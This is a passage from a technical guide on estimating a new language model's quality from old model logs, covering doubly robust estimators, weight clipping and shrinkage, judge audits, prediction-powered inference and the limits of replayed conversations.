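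In their simulation with exact weights, coverage fell from above 0.8 for responses of 25 tokens to below 0.01 for 400 tokens when the policies differed moderately or strongly. The simulated tokens all came from the same distribution, so long responses had almost the same average surprisal. Real prompts differ much more in how predictable their answers are. Suppose that average surprisal has a standard deviation of 0.2 between responses, and that the old model's responses are as predictable under the old model as the new model's are under the new model. In the earlier example with 800 tokens and s = 0.2, the average surprisal under the new model would then be only 0.02 higher for the old model's responses than for the new model's. Coverage would be about 0.88, even though the average weight in a typical log of 1,000 was 0.01.

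### The gap between the two estimates

The remaining checks use labels. The gap between the doubly robust and direct estimates is the correction itself:

V̂(DR) − V̂(direct) = (1/n) Σ ŵ (r − q̂)

By default, Landesberg and Narayan flag a correction whose confidence interval excludes zero. That rule suits their estimator, which subtracts one calibrated judge score from another. With human labels, a nonzero correction may properly offset the judge's error, as the +0.10 offset its preference for brevity. The developer should stop if the correction takes the estimate outside the possible range or is larger than any plausible error of the judge.

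A small gap between the doubly robust and direct estimates is harder to interpret. The judge may be accurate on average, or the correction may be close to zero only because nearly all the weights are. The developer can tell these apart by adding 0.10 to every prediction, which raises the direct estimate by 0.10. With good weights, the correction falls by about the same amount and the doubly robust estimate hardly changes. If the doubly robust estimate also rises by almost 0.10, the correction is not working, and the agreement between the two estimates is not evidence that the judge is accurate.

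Planting the error on only one kind of response is a stricter test. In the running example, adding 0.10 to the predictions for detailed responses raises the direct estimate by 0.06. The right weights remove all of that increase, but the wrong ones remove only 0.024 of it. The test covers only the kinds of error the developer thinks to plant, and it does not measure the size of the judge's real errors.

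### Changing the clipping limit

To see how much the estimate depends on its largest weights, the developer can recompute it with a series of clipping limits c:

V̂(c) = V̂(direct) + (1/n) Σ min(ŵ, c) (r − q̂)

With weights capped at c, the estimate is the direct estimate at c = 0 and the ordinary doubly robust estimate once c exceeds the largest weight. If the estimate levels off well before c reaches the largest weight, the largest weights have little effect. If it is still changing by more than the difference the developer cares about, a few records determine the result and the work should stop. In the rare-response example, the average estimate rises by 0.0002 for each unit added to c, until c reaches the estimated weight of 100. It equals the true value at c = 20, but the developer couldn't identify that point from the curve.

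A flat curve may only mean that the correction has vanished, or that both parts are wrong and the resulting error barely changes with the limit. In simulations by Yang and colleagues with poor overlap and both models wrong, trimming at 0.05 and at 0.1 gave similar results, but much of the bias remained. The developer should also fix the limit for the final estimate before seeing the curve, or they may pick the limit that gives the answer they want.

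### Placebo evaluations

A placebo evaluation applies the whole procedure to a model whose value the developer knows. The simplest choice is the logging model, because the average label in the log estimates its value directly. *Off-Policy Evaluation*, a teaching notebook, includes the logging policy among the six policies it evaluates. The average reward in its simulated log is 62.76, and the logging policy's true value is 62.82.

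The developer can check the weights by treating the old model as if it were new. This means scoring its stored responses with the same software and settings used for the new model, then dividing the resulting probabilities by the saved ones. The two probabilities in each weight must come from separate calculations, because dividing a saved number by itself always gives 1. Using an identical copy of the old model to write fresh responses tests the rest of the procedure as well. All the copy's weights should be 1, and its estimated value should match the log's average within sampling error. If either is clearly wrong, the developer should fix the scoring before evaluating anything else.

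Passing this check with a copy of the logging model is only weak evidence that the procedure works for a different model. The correct weights for a copy are all equal, so a procedure that gives every record a weight of 1 passes perfectly.

A past model with its own labels is a harder test. The developer hides those labels, estimates the model's value from the other logs, and compares the result with the labelled average:

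z = (estimate − known value) / √(SE² + SE²(known))

If the estimate for a past model differs from its known value by more than two combined standard errors, the developer should stop the work. The past model should differ from the logging model about as much as the new one does, which the developer can judge from the raw weights. With a combined standard error of 0.05, a single test has an 80% chance of detecting an error only if the error is at least 0.14. Testing several past models gives better evidence, but even if ten out of ten 95% intervals contain the known values, their true coverage could be as low as 74%. The new model may also be unlike all the past ones if its developers trained it against the judge.

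### The transport audit

The checks above don't show whether the judge is accurate on the new model's responses. Before paying for labels, the developer can check whether the new model's judge scores fall within the range that the calibration labels covered. Landesberg and Narayan don't report absolute values if more than 5% of the scores fall outside that range and the calibration curve is flat at its ends.

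The *transport audit* tests the judge directly. The developer draws m of the new model's responses at random, has people label them, and tests whether the average error is zero:

t = ē / (s_e/√m), where e = r − q̂

Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels for each policy. The developer must not have used these labels to calibrate the judge. A significant result means the direct estimate is biased for this model, so the developer should recalibrate or rely on human labels alone. The developer can also use the same labels to correct the estimate.

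Passing the audit is less informative, because a small sample can easily miss a bias. The smallest average error that a 5% test detects 80% of the time is

2.8 × s_e/√m

The standard deviation s_e may be around 0.2 when people give graded scores and the judge predicts them well. It is often close to 0.5 for yes-or-no labels.

| Labels | Detectable bias, s_e = 0.2 | Detectable bias, s_e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
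| 50 | 0.079 | 0.198 |
| 100 | 0.056 | 0.140 |
| 200 | 0.040 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.044 |

An audit of this size easily detects an error as large as the 0.31 on deliberately unhelpful responses. But with 100 yes-or-no labels, a judge with a bias of 0.05 would still pass the audit 83% of the time. Detecting a bias of 0.02 would take about 4,900 labels. Testing four policies with a Bonferroni correction, which lowers each test's significance level to 1.25%, raises every figure in the table by another 19%.

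In a sample result that Landesberg and Narayan give for their software, the average error over 48 labels is +0.007, with an interval from −0.05 to +0.06, and the software marks this as a pass. The bias could still be larger than many improvements between model versions. A safer rule is to choose the largest acceptable bias in advance and pass the judge only if the whole interval lies within it. For a limit of 0.05, an unbiased judge would have an 80% chance of passing with about 170 labels at s_e = 0.2, or 1,050 at s_e = 0.5. In the software's current documentation, *CJE*, a result can be pass, fail or inconclusive, and a judge calibrated on another policy counts as unchecked until a held-out audit.

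The audit also tests only the judge's average error. A judge that overrates code by 0.10 and underrates essays by 0.10 passes if the new model writes equal amounts of both, even though the judge's estimates for each are wrong. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the average error within ten groups of responses, which requires more labels.

### A worked verdict

Suppose a developer has 2,000 labelled responses from an old model with a win rate of 0.56, and 2,000 fresh responses from a new one. An improvement of 0.05 would justify replacing the old model. These are invented results:

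| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Scoring the same responses twice | identical |
| Average weight | 0.62 (standard error 0.11) |
| Average length, weighted log and fresh responses | 240 and 310 tokens |
| Effective sample size | 31 |
| Largest weight's share | 14% |
| Tail index, top 5% | 0.9 |
| Target-typicality coverage | 0.74 |
| Direct estimate | 0.64 |
| Doubly robust estimate | 0.66 (standard error 0.05) |
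| Clipped at 5, 20 and 50 | 0.62, 0.61 and 0.63 |
| Identical copy: average weight, effective sample size | 1.00, 98% |
| Past model with a known value of 0.58 | 0.63 (standard error 0.05) |
| Audit of 200 labels, average of r − q̂ | −0.06 (interval −0.125 to +0.005) |

The scoring is repeatable, but the average weight is more than three standard errors below 1, and after weighting, the logged responses are shorter on average than the new model's. Detecting an improvement of 0.05 would take about 690 effective records, and the log provides 31. One record has 14% of the weight, and the tail index is too low for the standard error to be reliable. Coverage is above 0.7, but that cannot make up for the other failures.

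The difference of only 0.02 between the direct and doubly robust estimates is less reassuring than it looks. The standard error of 0.05 is too small because the weights average well below 1, and normalising the weights would raise it to about 0.08. The clipped estimates are all below the direct estimate and the unclipped one is above it, so even the direction of the correction depends on the largest weights.

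The identical copy passes, so a scoring error is an unlikely cause and poor overlap is more likely. The past model's estimate is one standard error from that model's known value, but this test would probably not have detected an error smaller than 0.10. The developer should therefore discard the doubly robust estimate.

That leaves the judge's estimate of 0.64. The audit found no significant bias, but its interval is wide enough that the judge could be overrating the new model by as much as 0.125. The new model's win rate could therefore be anywhere from about 0.515 to 0.645. That range includes the old model's 0.56, so the developer cannot yet claim an improvement. Labelling another 600 of the new model's responses, for 800 in total, would halve the width of the audit's interval.

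## Clipping, shrinking and replacing the weights

If the weights fail these checks and the developer has only the logs, they can change the estimator. Many repairs replace each weight with a less extreme one, w̃. If the original weights were right, the bias formula gives the cost:

bias = −E₀[(w − w̃)(q − q̂)]

The developer accepts this bias so that the estimate depends less on a few records.

### A log with one weight of 100

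Suppose the old model gives ordinary answers 99.8% of the time and worked examples 0.2% of the time, and the new model gives them 80% and 20% of the time. The right weights are 0.80 and 100. People prefer the ordinary answers to a competitor's 60% of the time and the worked examples 70% of the time, so the new model's true win rate is 0.62. The judge predicts win rates of 0.55 and 0.50, so the direct estimate is 0.54.

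A log of 500 labelled responses happens to contain one worked example, labelled by one person. If the labels on the 499 ordinary answers average 0.60, those answers raise the estimate by 0.04. The worked example adds 100 × 0.5/500 = 0.10 if its label is 1 and subtracts 0.10 if its label is 0, so the doubly robust estimate is either 0.68 or 0.48.

### Clipping, switching and shrinking

Clipping the weights at 10 reduces the worked example's effect from 0.10 to 0.01, so the estimate becomes 0.59 or 0.57. The developer then has to assume that the judge's average error is small on responses with weights above 10.

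*Switching* goes further and relies on the judge alone for those responses. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, proposed it under the name SWITCH. The doubly robust version sets every weight above a threshold τ to zero in the correction:

V̂ = V̂(direct) + (1/n) Σ ŵ (r − q̂), summing only over records with ŵ ≤ τ

With τ = 10, the estimate is 0.58 whatever the label on the worked example.

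Wang and colleagues also proved that if prompts rarely repeat and nothing guarantees that the outcome model approaches the truth, no estimator can improve on the worst-case error of weighting by more than a constant factor. That constant can be as large as several hundred in the proof, so there is still a lot of room for improvement in practice. In their tests on classification data, SWITCH often had a far lower error than earlier methods. The theory is more favorable when there are few actions and no context, as when a system always picks from the same short list of replies. *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) shows that switching is then optimal in the worst case, up to a constant factor, and becomes ordinary weighting when the log is large enough.

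Clipping and switching were rules of thumb until Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2020), in *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage*, derived the weights from an objective. They look for the weights, between 0 and w, that minimise an upper bound on the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. For labels and predictions between 0 and 1, no error r − q̂ exceeds 1 in size. The bias is then at most E₀[w − w̃], and the variance depends mainly on E₀[w̃²]/n. Trading these off with a constant λ means minimising, for each record,

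2λ(w − w̃) + w̃²

The minimum is at w̃ = λ if w is larger than λ, and at w̃ = w otherwise. This is clipping, so clipping is the best choice for a developer who knows nothing about the judge's accuracy.

Their second bound uses the outcome model's average squared error on its training data. The quantity to minimise becomes λ(w̃ − w)² + w²w̃², which gives

w̃ = λw / (w² + λ)

Small weights hardly change under this formula. The new weight rises to a peak of √λ/2 at w = √λ and then falls, so the records with the largest original weights have very little influence. With λ = 100, a weight of 10 becomes 5 and a weight of 100 becomes 0.99. The developer therefore relies most on the judge where the two models differ most.

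The table compares these repairs on the example, where the true value is 0.62. The last two columns describe repeated logs of 500 records each, with a very large number of fresh responses.

| Method | Label 1 | Label 0 | Average over logs | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.540 | 0.080 |
| Doubly robust | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.620 | 0.101 |
| Clipped at 10 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.584 | 0.041 |
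| Switched at 10 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.580 | 0.044 |
| Shrunk, λ = 100 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.580 | 0.044 |

All three repairs are biased, but they have less than half the error of the ordinary doubly robust estimate, which is unbiased. They keep the useful correction from the ordinary answers and drop most or all of the correction for the worked examples. With 5,000 records, however, the ordinary estimate's RMSE would fall to 0.032, while the RMSE with clipping at 10 would fall only to 0.037 because the bias from clipping stays the same. The clipping limit should therefore be higher for a larger log.

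Su and colleagues tested their estimators under 108 conditions: nine classification data sets, six logging policies, and rewards with or without noise. The action was a guess at the class, and the reward was 1 for a right guess. In the noisy version, they flipped the reward a quarter of the time. They compared the formulas using the best λ for each log, which requires knowing the true value. When they fitted the outcome model by ordinary or weighted least squares, clipping was significantly better than the second formula in 55 to 58 conditions and worse in 28 to 30. Without an outcome model, the second formula was better in 51 conditions and worse in 21. These results are surprising because they had expected the second formula's bound to be tighter when the outcome model is accurate.

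The developer has to choose λ without knowing the new model's true quality. Su and colleagues estimate the squared bias and the variance for each candidate λ and pick the one with the smallest sum. One version of this rule adds two standard errors to the bias estimates as a safety margin. It was by far the best method when rewards had no noise, but did much worse when they were noisy. The version without the margin did well in both cases, and Su and colleagues recommend it. Developers should prefer it too, because human preferences are noisy.

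They also found that shrinkage changes which training weights work best for the outcome model. The ordinary doubly robust estimate did best when each record was weighted by its importance weight in training, and the shrunk estimates did best with the square of that weight. This makes sense because a shrunk estimate relies more on the outcome model where the importance weights are large.

### Keeping the estimate in range

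Other repairs prevent impossible answers. The simplest is to normalise the correction:

V̂ = V̂(direct) + Σ ŵ (r − q̂) / Σ ŵ

Normalising the weights so that they sum to one makes the correction a weighted average of the judge's errors, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. An estimated win rate can still fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but only by a limited amount. Normalising also introduces a small bias that disappears as the log grows. When Robins and colleagues reran Kang and Schafer's simulation with both models wrong and 1,000 people, normalising reduced the RMSE from 84 to 14.

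The two kinds of bounded estimator described earlier stay fully in range. For the kind that averages predictions, the developer can refit the judge with a weighted logistic regression of the label on the judge's score. This makes the weighted errors sum to zero, so the correction is zero. For the kind that averages labels, the developer adjusts the weights until the weighted average prediction on the log matches the average prediction on the fresh responses.

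Both are still doubly robust, but neither is exactly unbiased. Robins and colleagues show that no exactly unbiased estimator is guaranteed to stay between 0 and 1 for a yes-or-no outcome, even when the probabilities are known. They argue that staying in that range matters more than being unbiased when the weights vary greatly.

An estimate can stay in range and still be unstable. In the worked-example log, the weights already average 1 and give the right shares of the two kinds of response, so normalising them changes nothing. Both bounded constructions also give 0.68 or 0.48 if the refitted judge makes the same prediction for every response of a given kind.

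Testa and colleagues propose *adaptive correction clipping* as a remedy for double fragility. It limits the last term of the rearranged formula, T = (1/n) Σ ŵ q̂, instead of the individual weights.

The method keeps T between the smaller of the direct and weighted estimates minus a slack δ and the larger one plus δ. In the earlier harm-rate example, the direct and weighted estimates were both 0.010 and T was 0.050, which gave an estimate of −0.030. With δ = 0, the method lowers T to 0.010, and the estimate becomes 0.010, compared with a true value of 0.002.

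Testa and colleagues prove that the error is at most δ more than the larger of the two simple estimates' errors. The method is also consistent if either part is right. The guarantee is weak when one simple estimate is very poor, as the weighted estimate often is for long text. In the earlier example with brief and detailed responses, the doubly robust estimate of 0.524 lies between the other two, so the method leaves its error of 0.156 unchanged.

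In their rerun of Kang and Schafer's simulation with both models wrong, adaptive clipping reduced the RMSE from 21.9 to 3.8 with 200 people and from 77.6 to 2.2 with 1,000. Regression alone still had slightly lower RMSEs, 3.3 and 1.7. With 1,000 people, clipping raised the coverage of the 95% intervals from 72.2% to 96.6%, but the intervals were still 43.5 wide on average, far wider than necessary for an estimate with an RMSE of 2.2.

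The method's results depend heavily on the slack, δ. Testa and colleagues recommend σ ln(n)/n^(1/4), where σ is a scale factor for the outcome. If σ is the standard deviation, this gives about 44 in the simulation with 1,000 people. The method reduced the median error there from 5.3 to 1.7, which it could not have done with a slack that large, so the simulation must have used a much smaller one. For a win rate and 500 records, the recommended slack is about 0.64, so large that the method would almost never change the estimate. With δ = 0, the method can discard a good correction. If the worked-example log had contained only ordinary answers, the doubly robust estimate would have been 0.58 and the method would have moved it back to the judge's 0.54.

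### Weights on a summary of the response

The developer can also compute weights for a summary of each response instead of its exact text. In the running example, 60% of the new model's responses and 20% of the old model's are detailed, so a detailed response gets a weight of 3. These weights vary less because they ignore differences in wording, and the developer can compute them by counting responses, without any text probabilities.

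This works without an outcome model if, for a given prompt, the summary contains everything about the response that affects the label. The doubly robust version only needs the judge's average error to be the same for both models among responses with the same summary. Suppose the new model's detailed responses win 90% of the time instead of 80%, but the judge still predicts 80% for all detailed responses. The logged labels show no error, so the estimate misses an improvement of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The assumption fails whenever the new model has improved in a way that neither the summary nor the judge captures.

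Taufiq, Doucet and colleagues (2023), in *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, take this idea to its limit by using the label itself as the summary. A label's weight is its frequency under the new policy divided by its frequency under the old one, which equals the average ordinary weight among records with that label:

w(r) = E₀[ w(x, y) | r ]

Regressing the ordinary weights on the labels gives an estimate of the label weights. If the label weights are known exactly, the quality estimate based on them never has higher variance than ordinary weighting, and can have lower variance than the doubly robust estimate.

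The method doesn't help with yes-or-no labels. The weight of a win is the new model's win rate divided by the old one's, or 0.68/0.56 = 1.21 in the running example, so a developer who knew the weight would already know the new model's win rate. Estimating the weight by averaging the ordinary weights of the winning responses in the same log reproduces the ordinary weighted estimate. With detailed scores, the regression can smooth out some of the noise, but it adds bias. The method also has no outcome model to compensate for errors in the original weights.

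The optimal transport method of Xiang and colleagues, which had the lowest error in most of their benchmark comparisons, uses an *embedding* as its summary. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The method matches the weighted logged responses to the new model's responses, and chooses non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that make the average distance between matched embeddings as small as possible. Without further constraints, each new response gives its share of the weight to the nearest logged response, so the correction is the judge's average error on the labelled responses most similar to the new ones. In practice, Xiang and colleagues add a smoothing term that spreads the weight over several neighbours.

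The new assumption is that the judge's error changes smoothly across the embedding. If the error changes by at most L per unit of distance, the bias is at most L times the average distance between the new responses and the logged ones they are matched to. The assumption is doubtful for mathematics and code, where changing a single digit can make a correct answer wrong while barely changing its embedding.

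The embedding also has to provide overlap. In the Chatbot Arena tests, the new responses were about as close to the nearest logged response as to one another. In the RewardBench 2 tests, the logged responses were almost six times as far away.

More labels may reduce the error only slowly. The part of Xiang and colleagues' error bound that depends on the number of labels, n, shrinks like n^(−1/d), where d is the effective dimension of the embeddings, which they estimate at 24 to 29. At d = 24, doubling the labels reduces that part by 3%, and halving it would take about 17 million times as many labels. This rate is too slow to justify the usual confidence interval. The method performed well in their main simulations, but in those they gave it a two-number summary containing exactly the features that determined the label.

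### Why the usual interval may fail

With a fixed limit, clipping, switching and shrinking lose half of the double robustness guarantee. The estimate is still right if the judge is correct, but correct weights no longer ensure this, because these methods change them. In the worked-example log, clipping at 10 leaves a bias of −0.036 however many records the developer collects. With 500 records, the usual 95% interval would contain the true value only about 57% of the time. Dorn showed that the guarantee can still hold if the limit rises with the size of the log and both models keep improving. *Overlap, matching, or entropy weights* (2022) notes that trimming or truncating the weights often leaves a lasting bias in ordinary weighted estimates too.

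Choosing the limit after seeing the result adds another error. Suppose the developer computes the estimate with limits of 10 and 100 and reports the higher one. In logs with one worked example, they report 0.68 if its label is 1 and 0.57 if it is 0. Since the label is 1 in 70% of these logs, the reported value averages 0.647. This is too high, even though the estimate averages 0.620 with a limit of 100 and 0.584 with a limit of 10. The standard error does not account for this choice because it treats the limit as fixed.

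An automatic rule can have the same problem. Suppose the developer considers only clipping and keeps this judge. If the worked example's label is 1, the rule that Su and colleagues recommend picks a limit of about 50, which gives an estimate of 0.63. If the label is 0, the rule drops the correction, and the estimate is 0.54. The rule is designed to keep mean squared error low, which does not guarantee a valid interval.

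Ma and Wang (2018), in *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting*, show that a limit chosen from the data can still give valid intervals for weighted estimates. Their procedure picks the limit by a set formula, corrects for the resulting bias, and uses resampling instead of the normal curve. A developer with a simpler tool can choose the limit from the weights alone, before looking at any labels, and then widen the interval to allow for the bias. The weight that clipping removes is

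(1/n) Σ (ŵ − min(ŵ, c))

or 90/500 = 0.18 in the example. If the judge's average error on the affected responses is at most 0.3, the bias is at most about 0.18 × 0.3 = 0.054. Adding this to the usual margin of 0.04 turns 0.59 ± 0.04 into 0.59 ± 0.09, which includes the true 0.62. The calculation gives false reassurance if the log contains no worked examples, as happens 37% of the time, because there is then no large weight to clip.

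### When a repair is worthwhile

The average weight that clipping removes also shows how much the final estimate relies on the judge. If the judge makes the same error everywhere, it is the share of that error that remains. These are the expected values for a limit of 10 with exact weights, using the earlier normal approximation, where s is the standard deviation of the log-ratio per token:

| Tokens | s | Share of the judge's error that remains |
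|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | less than 0.01% |
| 200 | 0.1 | 8% |
| 200 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 800 | 0.2 | 99% |

For short outputs, such as a label or the choice of a tool, clipping does almost no harm and protects against an occasional bad weight. It also works for longer answers if the two models are nearly identical. At 200 tokens and s = 0.1, clipping leaves only 8% of the judge's error in the estimate and removes the largest weights, which cause much of the variance.

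Changing the weights is also practical when the new policy chooses from a few known options, such as prepared replies or a few samples from the old model. Best-of-4 sampling has no weight above 4, so its weights rarely need changing. With best-of-256 sampling, clipping or shrinking the weights could reduce the variance, and the developer can calculate how much weight this removes.

For long answers from a separately trained model, a clipped estimate is almost the same as the judge's own estimate. Summary weights can still add information in this case, but only if the developer has good reason to believe that the judge makes similar errors on similar responses from both models.

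## Generating fresh responses and labelling a sample

All of these repairs use old responses to estimate the quality of new ones. A developer who can run the new model can do better by giving it the logged prompts, having the judge score every response, and paying people to label a random sample. The weights then depend on labelling probabilities that the developer chose rather than on the probabilities of long texts.

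### Prediction-powered inference

Suppose the new model writes N responses and the developer picks n of them at random for labelling. The estimate is

V̂(PPI) = (1/N) Σ q̂(x′, y′) + (1/n) Σ (r − q̂(x′, y′))

where the first sum runs over all the responses and the second over the labelled ones. This is the simplest case of *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for means, medians and regression coefficients. They note that survey statisticians already knew the version for means as the difference estimator.

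It is also the doubly robust formula. Treat the N fresh responses as the log, so that the new model is both the logging policy and the target policy and every ratio of text probabilities is 1. Each response has a probability n/N of getting a label, so a labelled response has a weight of N/n and an unlabelled one has a weight of 0. The correction is then

(1/N) Σ (N/n)(r − q̂) = (1/n) Σ (r − q̂)

The weight error in the bias formula is exactly zero, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is.

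Suppose the judge scores 10,000 of the new model's responses and people label 400 of them. The standard deviation is 0.5 for the labels and 0.35 for the judge's errors, r − q̂. The labels alone give a standard error of 0.5/√400 = 0.025. With the judge, the correction has a standard error of 0.35/√400 = 0.0175, and sampling error in the average prediction raises the total to about 0.018. Matching that precision without a judge would take about 780 labels. If the new model is compared with the old one, 400 labels and the judge are enough to detect a true win rate of 0.55 about 80% of the time.

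All 400 labels have equal weight, so a few records cannot dominate the result and the usual confidence interval is reliable. The developer could also use the labels for the transport audit described earlier, but here it uses them to correct the judge's error, whether or not that error is statistically significant.

A weak judge can make plain PPI less precise than the labels alone. If people are evenly split and the judge agrees with them 70% of the time, with errors equally common in both directions, the standard error with 400 labels is 0.027, compared with 0.025 without the judge. Multiplying every prediction by a constant λ can fix this. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ and that a good choice makes it at least as precise as the labels alone. In this example the best λ is about 0.4, which lowers the standard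 error to 0.023.

These results assume that the developer did not train the judge on the same 400 labels. To use the labels for training too, the developer can split them into several parts and use each part to correct the scores of a judge trained on the others. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) shows that the estimate is still unbiased.

### Choosing which responses to label

The labelling probabilities do not have to be equal. Suppose the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the 40% of responses that contain code and 0.2 on the rest. The most efficient plan makes the number of labels in each group proportional to the group's size times its standard deviation, which here means labelling 250 of the 4,000 responses with code and 150 of the other 6,000. This reduces the standard error from 0.018 to 0.016 with the same number of labels.

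The developer then has to weight each error by one over the probability that the response was labelled. If the judge overrates code by 0.10 and is right about everything else, the correction should be −0.04, but the unweighted average over the 400 labels would be −0.0625. Scaled to average 1 over the labelled responses, the weights are 0.64 and 1.6, far less extreme than the weights for long texts.

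The developer has to give every response some chance of being picked for labelling, and set those probabilities before seeing any labels. Labelling only responses that users complained about or that look interesting would bring back the selection problem of a preference log.

### Why the old model's labels will not do

With labels on the old model's responses, the PPI formula is the unweighted correction that gave 0.48 instead of 0.68 in the example with brief and detailed responses. It has a bias of

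Eπ[q̂ − q] − E₀[q̂ − q]

which is the judge's average error on the new model minus its average error on the old one. Collecting more old labels narrows the interval around the wrong value.

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves a result that shows how large the difference can be when models improve. Suppose a judge marks answers to yes-or-no questions as correct when they match its own, and its own answers are right 80% of the time. The old model is right on every question the judge answers correctly and on half of the others, so its accuracy is 90%. The new model is also right on every question the judge answers correctly, and on three quarters of the others, so its accuracy is 95%.

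| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 80% | 80% |
| Both wrong | 10% | 5% |
| Judge's score | 90% | 85% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 95% |

The new model's score falls with every question that it gets right and the judge gets wrong. The judge's average error on the old model is zero, so the old labels produce no correction and the new model appears worse. Labelling a random sample of the new model's answers would reveal an average error of +0.10, and correcting for it would raise the estimate to 95%. Dorner and colleagues prove that such a judge always ranks models in reverse order if every model correctly answers all the questions that the judge gets right.

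High agreement does not rule out a large bias. A judge that agrees with people on 85% of responses can still have a bias of 0.15 if all its errors go in the same direction.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues also studied how much any correction of this kind can save. For yes-or-no labels and verdicts, they prove that no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box has a lower variance than PPI with the best λ. The judge multiplies the value of each label by at most

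1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. Their main theorem concerns a judge that agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. In that case, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at best double the effective number of labels, however many responses it scores.

Suppose the new model gets 90% of its answers right, and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. The judge is most useful if all its errors are false alarms, so that it catches every failure. It then rejects 20% of the answers, half of which are correct. This gives ρ² = 0.44, so 400 labels combined with the judge's verdicts are at most as precise as 720 labels alone.

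In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, the best possible saving from a judge's yes-or-no verdicts was below a factor of two, and often well below it. The only exception was when strong judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead increased the saving, but it exceeded a factor of two only for models weaker than the judge.

The theorem's condition rarely holds for win rates. A model with a win rate of 0.55 meets it only if the judge agrees with people at most 55% of the time, and most judges agree more often than that. The formula still implies modest savings. If people are evenly split and the judge's errors are equally common in both directions, 80% agreement multiplies the effective number of labels by 1.6, 85% by almost 2 and 90% by 2.8. The example with 400 labels corresponds to about 86% agreement.

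Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. Specialised predictors can also do better. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 labels with an image classifier's predictions and 449 without. In a study of gene expression, they needed 764 labels with predictions and 900 without. The interval based on predictions alone missed the true value in all of their applications.

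The developer could instead use the same labels to correct for false positives and false negatives, as mentioned earlier. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* compares the two approaches and finds that PPI is often, but not always, more reliable for a given labelling budget.

### Raters who differ from users

Choosing the responses to label at random ensures that they represent the new model, but the raters may not represent its users. Suppose 80% of raters are under 40, compared with half of users, and people under 40 prefer the new model's response 60% of the time, while older people prefer it 40% of the time. The labels would then give a win rate of 56%, although the win rate among users is 50%.

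The developer can correct this by weighting the raters, with weights of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for younger raters and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for older ones. These weights reduce 400 labels to an effective sample size of 256. Raters also skip items, so a complete correction divides each weight by the probability that a rater of that type finishes an item of that type. The developer has to estimate that probability, so the weights are no longer known by design.

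*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) presents a doubly robust estimator for this problem. Its outcome model predicts a person's rating from the text, the person's characteristics and a "persona" rating, which an LLM judge gives when told to answer as someone with those characteristics would. The weights correct for differences in raters and content, and for skipped items. One version estimates the weight's two parts separately and divides one by the other. Another estimates the whole weight directly, which avoids dividing by a small and uncertain probability.

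Guerdan and colleagues tested the estimators on fully simulated data and on two sets of real conversations, varying the quality of the persona ratings and how much the raters and content differed from the target. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the true value, averaged over these settings:

| Method | Simulated | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPI with tuned λ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
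| PPI with a recalibrated judge | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, weights in two parts | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

The labelled and target responses came from different kinds of conversation, so PPI's failure here is not evidence against random labelling. The results do show that double robustness can help greatly when the conversations differ, and that how the weights are estimated matters as much as the formula. Only the DICES test used human ratings as the truth, and even the best method fell short of 95% on it. For PRISM, GPT-5 supplied the ratings that were treated as human.

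The method assumes that raters and users with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same text the same way. A healthy rater and a patient of the same age may disagree about a medical answer, and weighting by age won't correct for that.

### Later turns of a conversation

Running the new model on logged prompts works as described for the first message of a conversation. By the fifth message, the prompt includes the old model's four replies and the user's reactions to them. The new model can continue from there, but in real use it would have produced a different history.

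Suppose the old model makes a mistake in its first reply 20% of the time and the new model 5% of the time. The new model's second reply is good 50% of the time after a mistake and 90% of the time otherwise. Replaying the old conversations gives an estimated share of good second replies of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. In its own conversations, the new model would score 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.88. Labelling more of the replayed replies cannot reveal the difference, because the labels are correct for those replies, which follow the old model's first replies instead of the new model's.

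*Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey, calls this kind of test *static* because the model's reply doesn't affect later turns. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark for models that call software functions, gives every model the same correct history and warns of the opposite error, that models can learn from this history and score too high on later turns.

Experiments confirm that a model's earlier replies affect its later ones. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took 2,973 conversations in which users revealed a task bit by bit. They replaced all but the last of the model's replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write the last one again. Scores rose by 0.027 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also replaced the earlier replies one at a time in 237 conversations chosen because they had gone badly. At least one replacement improved the result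 in 64% of these conversations, but most replacements made no difference. The users' messages stayed the same throughout, so the experiments do not measure how users would react to different replies, or the effect of substituting one model's history for another's.

The developer could weight each history by the new model's probability of writing the earlier replies, divided by the old model's, but this would bring back the extreme weights that fresh generation was meant to avoid. Reporting first turns separately is simpler, because the problem does not arise there.

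### How laboratories replay conversations

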